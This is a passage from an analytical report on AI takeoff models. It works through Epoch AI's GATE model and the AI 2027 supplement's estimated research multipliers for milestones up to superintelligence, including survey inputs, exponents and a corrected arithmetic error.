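The index i places each task on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. N(i) is the number of digital workers on task i, c(i) is the computation the planner allocates to that task each year, and R(i) is the computation one digital worker needs each year. The last factor in R(i) is the minimum computation needed to run a worker, which rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch based the low figure on early software for reading printed characters and set the high one somewhat above an estimate for the human brain.

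The squared factor increases the inference compute needed for tasks that the largest training run, C_T, is too small to handle otherwise. C(i) is the training compute at which task i no longer needs this extra inference compute. If C(i) is ten times C_T, the task's digital workers need 100 times the minimum inference compute. Extra inference compute can make up for a training shortfall of at most about 316-fold, which requires 100,000 times the minimum.

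For a task halfway along the scale, when AI can barely do it, one digital worker needs about 3 × 10^24 operations a year, which would occupy roughly 100 Nvidia H100 chips with 2025 software. After training runs have grown 316-fold, one H100 can run about a thousand digital workers. The equation for f counts the task as automated as soon as AI can barely do it, although using AI for it may not make economic sense until much later.

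### The labour composite and its two settings

GATE combines human and digital workers with a CES function over all tasks:

T = (∫ [L(i) + N(i)]^ρ di)^(1/ρ).

T is the labour composite, the effective labour of the whole economy. L(i) is the number of people working on task i, and N(i) is zero for tasks that AI cannot do. The integral adds up the tasks from i = 0 to i = 1. As in Davidson's model, ρ is negative.

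Users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. In the default setting, these workers immediately spread out evenly across the remaining tasks. In the alternative, workers never change tasks, and the number on each task grows only with the population. Epoch's researchers regard the default as relatively aggressive and the alternative as extremely conservative. They plan to add intermediate cases, which are harder to solve because the planner's decisions about labour and AI investment then depend on each other.

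With full reallocation and unlimited digital workers, the composite can rise to at most 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ) times its level without AI, the same expression as Davidson's upper bound on research input. Without reallocation, each remaining task keeps its original staff. The automated tasks again drop out of the sum because ρ is negative, which leaves

[(1 − f) · 1^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − f)^(−1/ρ).

At 50% automation and ρ = −0.5, the bounds are 8 with reallocation and 4 without it, relative to an economy with no AI. GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, so the composite can rise from its starting level by at most a factor of 5.8 to 8 with reallocation and 3.2 to 4 without it, depending on how many digital workers there were at the start.

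### Following the gain through to software

Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of the labour composite, physical capital K and natural resources F:

Y = A · T^(1 − α − μ) · K^α · F^μ.

A is a constant for general productivity. With the preset values α = 0.35 and μ = 0, natural resources do not affect output, and output is proportional to T^0.65 if capital is fixed. If research keeps a fixed share of output, spending on software research rises by the same factor as output, and software growth rises by that factor to the power 0.14.

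The table shows both steps applied to the bounds for 50% automation, first with Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and then with GATE's preset of −0.65. The calculations hold capital and the level of software efficiency fixed to isolate the immediate effect.

| Upper bound at 50% automation | Labour composite | Output | Software growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5, people move | 8 | 3.9 | 1.21 |
| ρ = −0.5, people stay | 4 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
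| ρ = −0.65, people move | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.17 |
| ρ = −0.65, people stay | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.10 |

(The output of 2.0 in the last row equals Amdahl's 1/(1 − f) by accident, because the presets for ρ and α happen to cancel.)

In GATE, an eightfold gain in labour thus makes software improve at most 21% faster. In the Full Takeoff Model, eight times the research input initially makes software improve 4.3 times as fast. Most of the gap comes from the exponents. Lowering the parallelization penalty from 0.7 to GATE's 0.4 reduces the 4.3 to 2.3, and adding the factor for money and labour reduces it to 1.34. The rest of the gap arises because the gain in GATE passes through the wider economy, where labour is only one of the inputs.

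Over a longer period, the planner would also build more machines and buildings. If capital grows in proportion to output, output rises by the full factor of 8 and software growth by 34% when workers move, compared with a factor of 4 and 21% when they don't. The movement of workers therefore doubles the labour composite at 50% automation but raises software growth by only about a tenth.

More automation adds little to the speedup while the research share stays fixed. At 90% automation, with ρ = −0.5 and unlimited digital workers, the labour composite is 1,000 times as large as without AI, but software growth is only 1.9 times as fast if people move to the tasks that aren't automated and 1.5 times as fast if they stay where they are, again with capital fixed.

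### The planner can raise the research share

The planner can change the share of output that goes to research, and this could easily matter more than automation. Doubling software growth takes 2^(1/0.14), or about 141, times the research spending. The starting budget is $5 billion, which is only 0.0045% of a world output of $110 trillion. The planner could therefore double the pace of software progress without automating any more tasks by raising the budget to about $700 billion, or 0.6% of output.

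By default, the planner also knows exactly how automation will unfold. A planner who foresees a large payoff from better AI has a reason to raise research spending years before AI can do much more work. Software progress may then speed up before the automation that justifies the spending arrives. Epoch AI warns that the investments GATE predicts near the start of a simulation can differ considerably from actual ones, because the planner chooses what would be best for consumers over the long run.

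Two optional additions make the planner more cautious. One accounts for a company capturing only part of the benefit of its research, because others can use the ideas too. At its preset value of 8, this addition makes the planner value research as if only an eighth of the money had any effect. The other makes the planner uncertain about how much AI can automate. In Epoch's example, investors start by assigning a 50% chance to automation stopping at half of all tasks, 30% to it stopping at 80%, and 20% to full automation. They invest less at first, and revise the odds as AI passes each limit.

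Neither addition makes research easier to automate. When software accelerates in a GATE run, the planner's spending may have caused most of the acceleration, so the run is weak evidence about the effect of automated research.

### What keeps the path smooth

In GATE, the cost per chip rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. With the presets, adding chips at a yearly rate of half the existing stock costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip. Adding the whole stock again in a year costs 10 times the normal price, and adding twice the stock costs 39 times. Expanding other capital at a rate of 100% a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. About 30% of chips also wear out each year, so the planner must keep buying chips to maintain the existing stock.

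The supply of digital workers limits the gain from each newly automated task. Digital workers need more compute to run on harder tasks, so the planner assigns fewer of them there. With GATE's presets, once AI does everything and the surcharges are gone, the best allocation puts roughly 280,000 times as many digital workers on the easiest task as on the hardest. The bounds in the table assume unlimited digital workers on every automated task. If AI labour is only ten times the human workforce, the eightfold gain falls to 4.6-fold, as in Davidson's model.

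Software growth also slows as it approaches a maximum. GATE multiplies g by

1 − log S / log S_max,

where S_max is the highest efficiency that software can reach. The preset is 10,000 times the 2025 level, compared with 10^12 in Davidson's model. (The two starting points differ, since Davidson counts from 2020 algorithms, but by far too little to explain the gap.) The table gives the fraction of growth that remains under each ceiling, before counting the effect of φ.

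| Software efficiency relative to 2025 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 75% | 92% |
| 100× | 50% | 83% |
| 1,000× | 25% | 75% |
| 10,000× | 0% | 67% |

The lower ceiling halves the growth of software efficiency once efficiency reaches 100 times its 2025 level. Offsetting this would take another 141-fold increase in research spending, so even a very determined planner cannot delay the slowdown for long.

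Epoch's researchers call the ceiling highly speculative and offer three rough arguments for it. The first estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier and finds that a leading system used about 10^10 times as much. The second compares a training requirement of 10^36 operations for human-level AI with the 10^24 or so that a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which leaves room for a 10^12-fold improvement. The third extrapolates from the decade after 2014, when algorithms improved by a factor of about 10,000. The researchers think another improvement of that size is more likely than not.

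Epoch chose 10,000, in line with the third argument. But a better-than-even chance of reaching 10,000 implies a higher median ceiling, and the other two arguments put it at least a million times higher. The preset therefore looks too low by Epoch's own reasoning. The paper allowed values from 50 to 10^8, and the current documentation allows 100 to 10^12.

Some of the smoothness comes from solving the model in one-year steps, which cannot show an acceleration within a few months, such as the one at the end of Davidson's simulation.

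### The dispute over investment

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that investment drives software research in GATE, whereas Davidson's model lets better software contribute directly to further research. They find that GATE's approach leads to a less aggressive takeoff but somewhat earlier dates for advanced AI, and they prefer Davidson's. They also consider GATE's software ceiling far too low.

To make the first objection precise, suppose AI does every task and the stock of chips and other capital is fixed. In Davidson's model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress accelerates if λ/φ, which corresponds to r·λ in the previous section, is greater than 1. In GATE, the same doubling multiplies output and research spending by only 2^0.65, or about 1.57. If research receives a fixed share of output, progress therefore accelerates only if λ/φ exceeds 1/0.65,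 or about 1.54.

The returns of 1.25 in Epoch's documentation pass Davidson's test but fail GATE's, even before the ceiling takes effect. The exponents in the paper, 0.14 and 0.32, give a ratio of 0.44, which fails both tests. Acceleration in GATE must therefore come from more chips, more capital or a larger research share, all of which the planner has to fund.

Measuring research in dollars also ignores that the same budget buys more AI labour as chips and algorithms improve. If running AI became 100 times cheaper, a laboratory that spent its whole budget on AI researchers could employ 100 times as many, but the equation would give the same rate of progress. The argument that spending becomes a better measure as AI replaces human researchers therefore holds only if the modeller corrects for the falling price of AI labour, which GATE does not do.

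The 0.35 factor raises a similar difficulty because it describes a market in which some of the extra money goes into higher prices for scarce labour. Companies that can copy AI researchers face less of this scarcity, although they may still bid up the price of chips. Users can set λ as high as 1, in which case the 3.9-fold rise in output would make software improve 3.9 times as fast, but GATE keeps the value they choose constant throughout the simulation.

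Epoch's researchers also doubt that automated research should be central to such a model. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Matthew Barnett, who contributed to it, argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, economists attribute only about 20% of labour productivity growth to research and development, and most of the rest to more capital per hour worked. If that pattern holds, AI that does ordinary work across the economy will be worth more than AI that does research.

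Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from outside research, but expect automated research to produce very capable AI in a short time first. These claims are compatible because research can speed up greatly even if it accounts for little of the economic gain. The 20% figure concerns only research's share of that gain, so it is a reasonable defence of GATE as a model of economic growth but a much weaker defence of it as a model of takeoff speed.

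Erdil and Barnett's other arguments concern speed. They think returns to AI research are probably near or below 1 after accounting for its need for experiment compute and data. If returns start above 1, they expect them to fall below 1 before efficiency improves tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland use much higher returns, with a median of about 4. They argue that the usual measurements capture how much less compute it takes to reproduce old capabilities, but miss the value of reaching new ones. Nobody has a good way to measure that value, so this part of the dispute rests largely on intuition.

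They also disagree about the order in which AI will automate jobs. Erdil and Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning, including acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of long projects. By the time AI can do the whole job, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too, so broad automation would come at about the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research to be automated early because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, already have the data, and need only cognitive skills for it.

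Anthropic's figures for 2026 partly support each side. AI writes most of the company's approved code, which fits the prediction of early automation, but it does only about a quarter of the research and development work with no more than high-level supervision.

The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with GATE's presets. With λ at 0.14, the 2.5- to 3-fold speedup in software progress that Cotra inferred from it would take roughly 700 to 2,600 times the research spending. GATE describes the whole world, so one company's pace cannot refute it. More chips for experiments may explain much of the acceleration, but GATE's research budget includes neither those chips nor the other likely cause, the AI that helped the researchers.

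As of late November 2026, Epoch AI documents the same equations as in the 2025 paper and has not added the direct link from automation to research. It plans to model general productivity more realistically in a future version. Epoch describes GATE's results as conditional on their assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the broad dynamics more reliable than the numbers. It also expects GATE to predict poorly close to and after full automation. For example, once AI can do every task in the simulation, the planner stops training better AI because GATE contains no tasks beyond those people can do.

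## The AI 2027 supplement (2025): multipliers estimated for named milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement covers the period from AI that can do all of a laboratory's coding to superintelligence. GATE is weakest in this period, around and after the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland name four levels of AI ability and estimate a progress multiplier for each directly, without using the share of research that is automated. They base the estimates on their own judgement and small surveys of researchers.

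The AI 2027 supplement turns multipliers into dates by estimating how many years humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next on a fixed stock of chips, then dividing by a multiplier that rises along the way. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of three years of human work, which takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed. He considers the estimate of human-only years the weakest part of the method because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for one.

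The method has no CES function or parallelization penalty, so the forecaster has to account for shortages of experiment compute and losses from parallel work when estimating each multiplier.

### The four milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All research coding, as well as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the company's best researcher | 25 |
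| Superintelligent AI researcher | All AI research, far better than the best researcher | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best professional | 2,000 |

The three research milestones also require that the company, using 5% of its compute, be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. The AI does not have to think 30 times as fast, and time spent waiting for experiments does not count. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5% because they expect AI companies to use about that share of their compute for automated research by then.

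The AI 2027 supplement projects that the leading company will have chips equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100s in 2027. A twentieth of those could run about 200,000 copies of the AI, which the supplement treats as equal to 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. The 50,000 agents are about 30 times as many as a research staff of 1,700. Counting both numbers and speed, research labour grows 900-fold, but the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher is only 25.

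The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher uses the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one, measured as a ratio. The AI must be two such gaps above the best researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition of superintelligence applies a similar standard to every cognitive task, but compares the best professional with the median of the whole field.

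In the comparison behind the progress multiplier, compute hardly grows, with or without AI. In the case without AI, researchers may still run experiments on AI systems and use them to generate training data. They may not let AI design, code or choose the experiments. Both cases start from the same state of knowledge, so the multiplier leaves out the slowdown that comes as researchers use up the easier ideas. (The AI Futures Project now calls the same quantity AI software R&D uplift.)

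### A superhuman coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a company whose chips are nearly always busy. One big training run takes most of the compute. Research teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to debug its code. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

A superhuman coder would, by definition, make the coding part of this cycle at least 30 times faster. The AI 2027 supplement raises this to roughly 100 because there are also 30 times as many agents, all as good as the company's best coder. Experiments still take as long as before, and people still need time to interpret the results and decide what to try next. The chips were already busy, so the company has to get more out of the chips it has instead of running more experiments of the same size.

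Most of the gain comes from using compute more flexibly. Suppose one round of a project takes 14 hours of coding and then 10 hours of running on a fifth of the company's chips. Giving the project all the chips cuts the run to 2 hours and the round from 24 hours to 16. That is a speedup of 1.5, a small gain for stopping everyone else's work. Once coding takes 8 minutes, giving the project all the chips cuts the round from about 10 hours to a little over 2, a speedup of almost 5. These invented hours reproduce the speedups that Kokotajlo and Lifland give, 1.5 before the milestone and about 5 after it. The company can now put its most valuable project first without leaving chips idle. The other projects have to wait, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a speedup of 1.5 to 3 for the company as a whole.

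Automated coding also lets teams redesign experiments to need less compute, and makes it worthwhile to shift effort to research that never needed much, such as the software scaffolding that helps a model use tools. AI coders can check every experiment for bugs before it starts and monitor it while it runs. The AI 2027 supplement reports that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight unattended, so a failed one can waste hours of compute. Experiments can also become more elaborate and test several variables at once. However, the AI coders are all copies of one system and may share blind spots that a varied human team would not.

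| Factor | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use of compute | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less wasted compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8 |

Each midpoint here is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product). The supplement gives a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 for the product of the factors. Treating each range as a 90% interval and assuming independent errors gives exactly that interval. The errors probably aren't independent, since someone who is too optimistic about smaller experiments is likely to be too optimistic about wasted compute as well. The product is 1.9 if every factor is at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor is at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their real uncertainty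 is wider than the 90% interval.

The AI 2027 supplement then rounds 5.8 down to 5, which it calls a guess, after considering factors the calculation leaves out. A superhuman coder would probably raise the multiplier by helping a little with choosing experiments. It could also raise it by building better training environments, which would make the next AI more capable without any new scientific insight. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than expected. The same method also gives an implausibly high result for the next milestone, which was another reason for caution.

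These ranges look narrow compared with the spread of estimates from AI researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked about several of the same gains in a scenario with vastly more AI labour of every kind. Their estimates ran from 5% to somewhere between tenfold and a hundredfold for better allocation of resources, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at smaller scale. One researcher pointed out that companies already optimise their use of chips heavily. Another warned that some techniques work only at large scale, which limits how far a laboratory can shrink its experiments.

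AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the scenario that the supplement accompanies, uses a slightly lower figure. Its leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

A recent estimate offers only a partial check on these multipliers, because it covers AI that still needs close supervision on most research work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario. If software accounts for half of progress, as the supplement assumes, the software progress multiplier is 2.4. A multiplier of 4 or 5 for fully automated coding looks reasonable by comparison, although the estimate depends on whether METR attributed the right share of the acceleration to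 AI.

### A superhuman AI researcher: 25

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses and interprets the experiments, so no human bottleneck remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its multiplier in three ways.

The AI 2027 supplement estimates further gains over a superhuman coder, with a factor of 1.5 to 3 from each of three sources: flexible use of compute, better debugging and early stopping, and smaller experiments. Even more sophisticated experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Research taste improves by a factor of 2 to 8 because many more agents think about each decision, and by another 1.5 to 5 because each agent is as good as the best person. Shared blind spots hurt a workforce of near-identical researchers more than a workforce of coders, which gives a factor of 0.3 to 1. The geometric midpoints of these ranges multiply to about 74. Multiplying that by the coder's speedup gives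 roughly 370 using the rounded value of 5, or 430 using 5.8. The supplement reports 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

The AI 2027 supplement rejects this as too high. Multiplying many factors is risky because they overlap. Stopping a bad experiment early, for example, saves less when the experiment was already small and well chosen.

### Building the multiplier from survey questions

The supplement's next estimate starts from a simpler situation, in which digital copies replace everyone at the company and finish tasks 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so for each day's worth of work, a copy has only a thirtieth of the compute that its human original had.

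Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much compute affects research speed. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. About 26% chose less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% chose between 1.2 and 2 times, and 37% chose more than twice as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question in a Slack poll. Their median answer was 1.18 times as fast, with a range from 1.01 to more than 1.5.

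The Slack poll also asked how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, with answers between 20% and 100%. The supplement lists six data points, but two come from one person, who answered separately for theoretical and empirical work.

The AI 2027 supplement lowers the 60% to 40% because research at frontier AI companies depends more on compute. This adjustment has a large effect, and no data from frontier researchers support its exact size. The supplement then extrapolates from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and gets 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% of normal effectiveness gives 6.6, which it rounds to 7.

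The extrapolation contains a small arithmetic error. If every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40%, a thirtyfold cut reduces it to

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.477 = 0.26.

The supplement prints this same formula but gives the answer as 0.22. The correct value makes the speedup 7.75. The Slack answers suggest that people lose more from a tenfold cut in compute than they gain from a tenfold increase, so further cuts may hurt even more. That could justify a figure below 26%, but the supplement does not make this argument.

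Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust the situation step by step until it matches the milestone.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 |
| Every worker is as good as the best | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 52 |
| The workers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 |

The factor of 3 for extra workers comes from brainstorming what they could usefully do when experiment compute is the bottleneck. They could watch each run and debate when to stop it, think much more about its design and analysis, and do work that needs little compute, such as theory.

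The factor for quality comes from a third survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25, compared with the authors' earlier guess of 4. The supplement does not report the spread. The authors place a real company, which has a mix of people, halfway between these two cases in ratio terms. Bringing everyone up to the best level therefore multiplies research speed by the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

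The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. Correcting the arithmetic error raises it to about 28, a much smaller effect than that of the step from 60% to 40%. With the Slack poll's 60%, thirtyfold speed would give a speedup of 14 and a final multiplier of about 52. With the poll's lowest answer, 20%, the speedup would be 2.8 and the final multiplier about 10.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether to adjust for AI workers' longer hours. AI workers don't sleep or take weekends off, so one that is 30 times as fast hour for hour does perhaps 60 to 100 times as much in a week. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, which would make the final multiplier about 37. Kokotajlo would keep the 7, partly because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking and partly because the polls asked only about a tenfold cut in compute.

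### The implied exponents on speed and copies

In this estimate, increasing researchers' speed raises progress much more than increasing their number. Thirty times the speed multiplies progress by 7, while thirty times the copies multiplies it by 3. In terms of the exponents that other takeoff models use, that is about 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for number. With these exponents, doubling every researcher's speed raises software progress by about 49%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 25%.

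The exponent on speed follows from the compute question. If research runs at 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, progress is proportional to compute to the power 0.40. A researcher who works s times as fast has 1/s of the compute per day of work, so progress is multiplied by s · (1/s)^0.40, which is s^0.60. The arithmetic error and the rounding together change the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57. Both are close to the 0.55 exponent on labour that Redwood Research assumed in its calculation.

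The exponent on copies (0.32) is smaller than the exponent on speed (0.57) because it reflects losses from parallel work as well as the shortage of experiment compute. Dividing the first by the second isolates the parallelization penalty, λ = 0.56, which is between the 0.7 in Davidson's model and the 0.4 that Epoch took from chess software. With this penalty, 30 times the copies are worth as much as nearly 7 times the speed (30^0.56). The estimate is very uncertain, since the supplement's range of 1.5 to 6 for the multiplier from extra copies corresponds to exponents between 0.12 and 0.53 and comes only from brainstorming. The econometric evidence on both exponents comes later in this report.

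These exponents apply to a company whose experiment compute stays the same. They also describe a single jump to 30 times the speed and 30 times the staff, so the first doubling of either might be worth considerably more than the last.

### Asking researchers directly

The third estimate uses answers from the five researchers interviewed for Forethought in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast, with compute for experiments and training growing at its usual rate. The AI workers would run on additional chips. The researchers estimated how long 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress would take under these conditions, though some answered for other periods.

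| Researcher | Speedup over the next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Speedup over longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 3.3 | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years) |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 (10 years) |

The geometric mean of the researchers' answers for the shortest period is a speedup of 5. The mean is almost the same for the longer periods, but researcher 4 expected the speedup to fade quickly, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

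Kokotajlo and Lifland make two adjustments to the 5. The interviewers had asked about overall AI progress, about half of which comes from bigger training runs, so they double the figure to get the speedup of software alone. (The exact figure is 9, not 10, because 9/2 + 1/2 = 5.) They then multiply by the same 2.5, since the interviews concerned copies of ordinary employees and the milestone requires copies of the best employees. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

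The authors were surprised that this came out so close to 26, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the factor of 2.5 from the eight friends, and an error there would move them together. The interview method also leaves out the discount for lack of diversity, although that discount applies equally when copies of the best researcher replace copies of a varied staff. Applying the same discount of about 0.49 would lower the interview-based multiplier to about 12.

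The two methods agree on the value of 900 times the labour without any improvement in its quality. The interviews gave an estimate of about 10, and the survey questions gave 21, or 10 with the discount for diversity.

The interviews also test the factor method. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that when they multiplied each researcher's estimates for separate gains, such as fewer bugs and better priorities, the geometric mean came to 14, nearly three times the direct answers. The coder's multiplier of 5.8 comes entirely from multiplying factors, so if it is too high to a similar degree, it should be 2 or 3.

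The individual answers make this correction less certain. Researcher 3's separate estimates multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20, and account for much of the gap. Researcher 5's multiply to only about 1.5, below the direct answer of 3 or more. According to Forethought, most of the separate estimates also concerned the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them does not give a speedup for research as a whole. The comparison still supports setting the coder's multiplier below 5.8, as the authors did, and perhaps lower than they set it.

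### From research taste to 250 and 2,000

By definition, the workforce doesn't grow or speed up after the superhuman AI researcher milestone. The multiplier still rises because the AI's research taste improves, so it learns more from each experiment.

The eight friends had also estimated how much of the gap between the best and the median researcher came from taste and how much from engineering. Their median estimate for taste alone was a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure above the researcher milestone because engineering is by then so plentiful that more of it hardly helps. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best person, which gives 3.25², or about 10.6. They round this to 10 and multiply it by 25 to get 250.

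Reaching superintelligence requires a further improvement, which the AI 2027 supplement measures in units the size of the previous one. Going from far above the best researcher at one company to far above the best in the whole field takes a little less than one unit. Matching that level at every cognitive task takes about half a unit more, assuming much of an AI's research skill carries over to other work. At a tenfold speedup per unit, the total of 1.25 units would multiply progress by 10^1.25, or about 18. The supplement lowers this to 8 because returns should diminish as AI approaches the limits of what is possible. Multiplying 8 by the previous milestone's 250 gives 2,000.

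The multiplier therefore depends heavily on the 3.25 figure. If the best researcher's taste were worth only twice the median's, the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher would be 100. If it were worth five times the median's, the multiplier would be 625. The AI 2027 supplement cites other evidence that the gap is large, including the very high pay of top researchers. High pay suggests that companies value the best people far above the median, but it also reflects competition between companies and knowledge of rivals' methods, so it can't be converted into a number for taste.

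The calculation also assumes that better taste multiplies progress without being limited by compute. Lifland says in the interview with AXRP that taste differs from coding in this respect. By his definition, taste that is five times better makes each unit of experiment compute yield five times as much, so improving taste acts like adding chips.

That holds only while much better experiments remain to be chosen. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the best possible choice of experiments could be at least 1,000 times as productive as the best people's choices, mainly because they see no levelling off in research taste at the top of the human range. They estimate that the median researcher at a frontier company already has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researcher has three times the taste of its median one. They guess that the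 ceiling is far above the best human, by analogy with the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. They suggest that the best person in a population of a thousand or a million Earths would have perhaps ten times the best taste found today.

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about this. One argued that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can be at choosing experiments, and that many people are already close to that limit. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others, so an AI that found more of those few would make much faster progress. The supplement's higher multipliers can be right only if something like the second view is true.

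Experiment time is another difficulty. A multiplier of 2,000 means making as much progress in a week as people would make in 38 years. According to the authors, a team at a laboratory today needs about a week for one small training run. Decades' worth of progress would therefore have to come from a few such runs, or from runs so small that they finish in minutes. Better research taste might make that possible, but a survey comparing colleagues at today's companies provides little evidence that it would.

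Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the multiplier must level off somewhere and that they do not know where. In the scenario, it reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. Such large values are also hard to interpret, because the multiplier compares AI with what people would have achieved in more time, and it is infinite for a discovery that people would never make. They suggest reading a figure like 1,000,000 as a rough average over fields where the AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields where no amount of human time would be enough.

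### Where the chips and the people go

The supplement has no counterpart to Davidson's factor of 1/(1 − f), which accounts for people who move to the remaining tasks. After a superhuman coder arrives, it is mainly compute that moves, to whichever project matters most at the time. None of the five factors includes the hours that former coders could spend choosing experiments.

The AI 2027 supplement describes leading scientists moving into new jobs, where they direct large teams of AI agents that carry out their ideas quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the company also keeps its human engineers, because managing the agents takes skills that the AI still lacks, especially research taste. This change in roles could make the multiplier of 5 too low, if people choose experiments better than the old division of labour allowed, or too high, if directing 50,000 fast agents leaves them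 less time to think.

At the next milestone the question does not arise, because AI also directs the research and the company no longer needs human researchers. But if the multiplier were defined using a company's actual staff, a company that dismissed its researchers would appear to have a much higher multiplier, because its progress without AI would collapse. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore compare every company with the staff and compute they project for the scenario's leading company, as if nobody had automated any research.

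## How AI 2027 fills the gap between milestones, and the Amdahl's law objection

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI's help would take a median of 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach the superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. Their forecast compresses this century of work into about one year.

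For the first gap, AI 2027 considers what a superhuman coder might still lack. It gives a 15% chance that the coder lacks nothing, because nobody predicts well which skills will be hardest for AI, and the first AI to master coding may already be an excellent researcher. It gives a 25% chance that the missing skills need new training environments but no extra compute, and people could build those environments in about 2 years. The remaining 60% is split evenly between skills that take much more compute to train and skills that need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. Either would take people about 5 years.

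The longer gaps rest on a rule like Davidson's, in which each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. People would need another 5 years to match the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5, to 15 years. By definition, the gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent one is twice the gap between the median and the best, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 to about 34 years, which adds the 19 years. This estimate is sensitive to the length of the step from median to best. If that step took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19.

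For the last gap, AI 2027 assumes one and a half jumps of that size, which works out to about 80 years. The simulation draws the inputs at random and gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

### From human years to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed at the coder's 5, the first gap would take 0.8 years instead of 4. But AI keeps improving as the company crosses the gap, so the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially with progress. The multiplier is m·k^x, where x is the fraction of the gap already crossed, m is the multiplier at the start, and k is the ratio of the final multiplier to the starting one. In the first gap, it is 5 at the start, 11 halfway and 25 at the end.

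If the whole gap takes H human years, a small step dx takes H·dx human years, or H·dx/(m·k^x) calendar years. Adding up these steps from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the calendar time

T = (H/m) · (1 − 1/k) / ln k.

For the first gap, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8/1.609, or 0.40 years. The table compares its results with the published medians. The last column shows how long each gap would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value throughout.

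| Gap ends with | Human-only years | Multiplier | Formula (years) | Published median (years) | Multiplier fixed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
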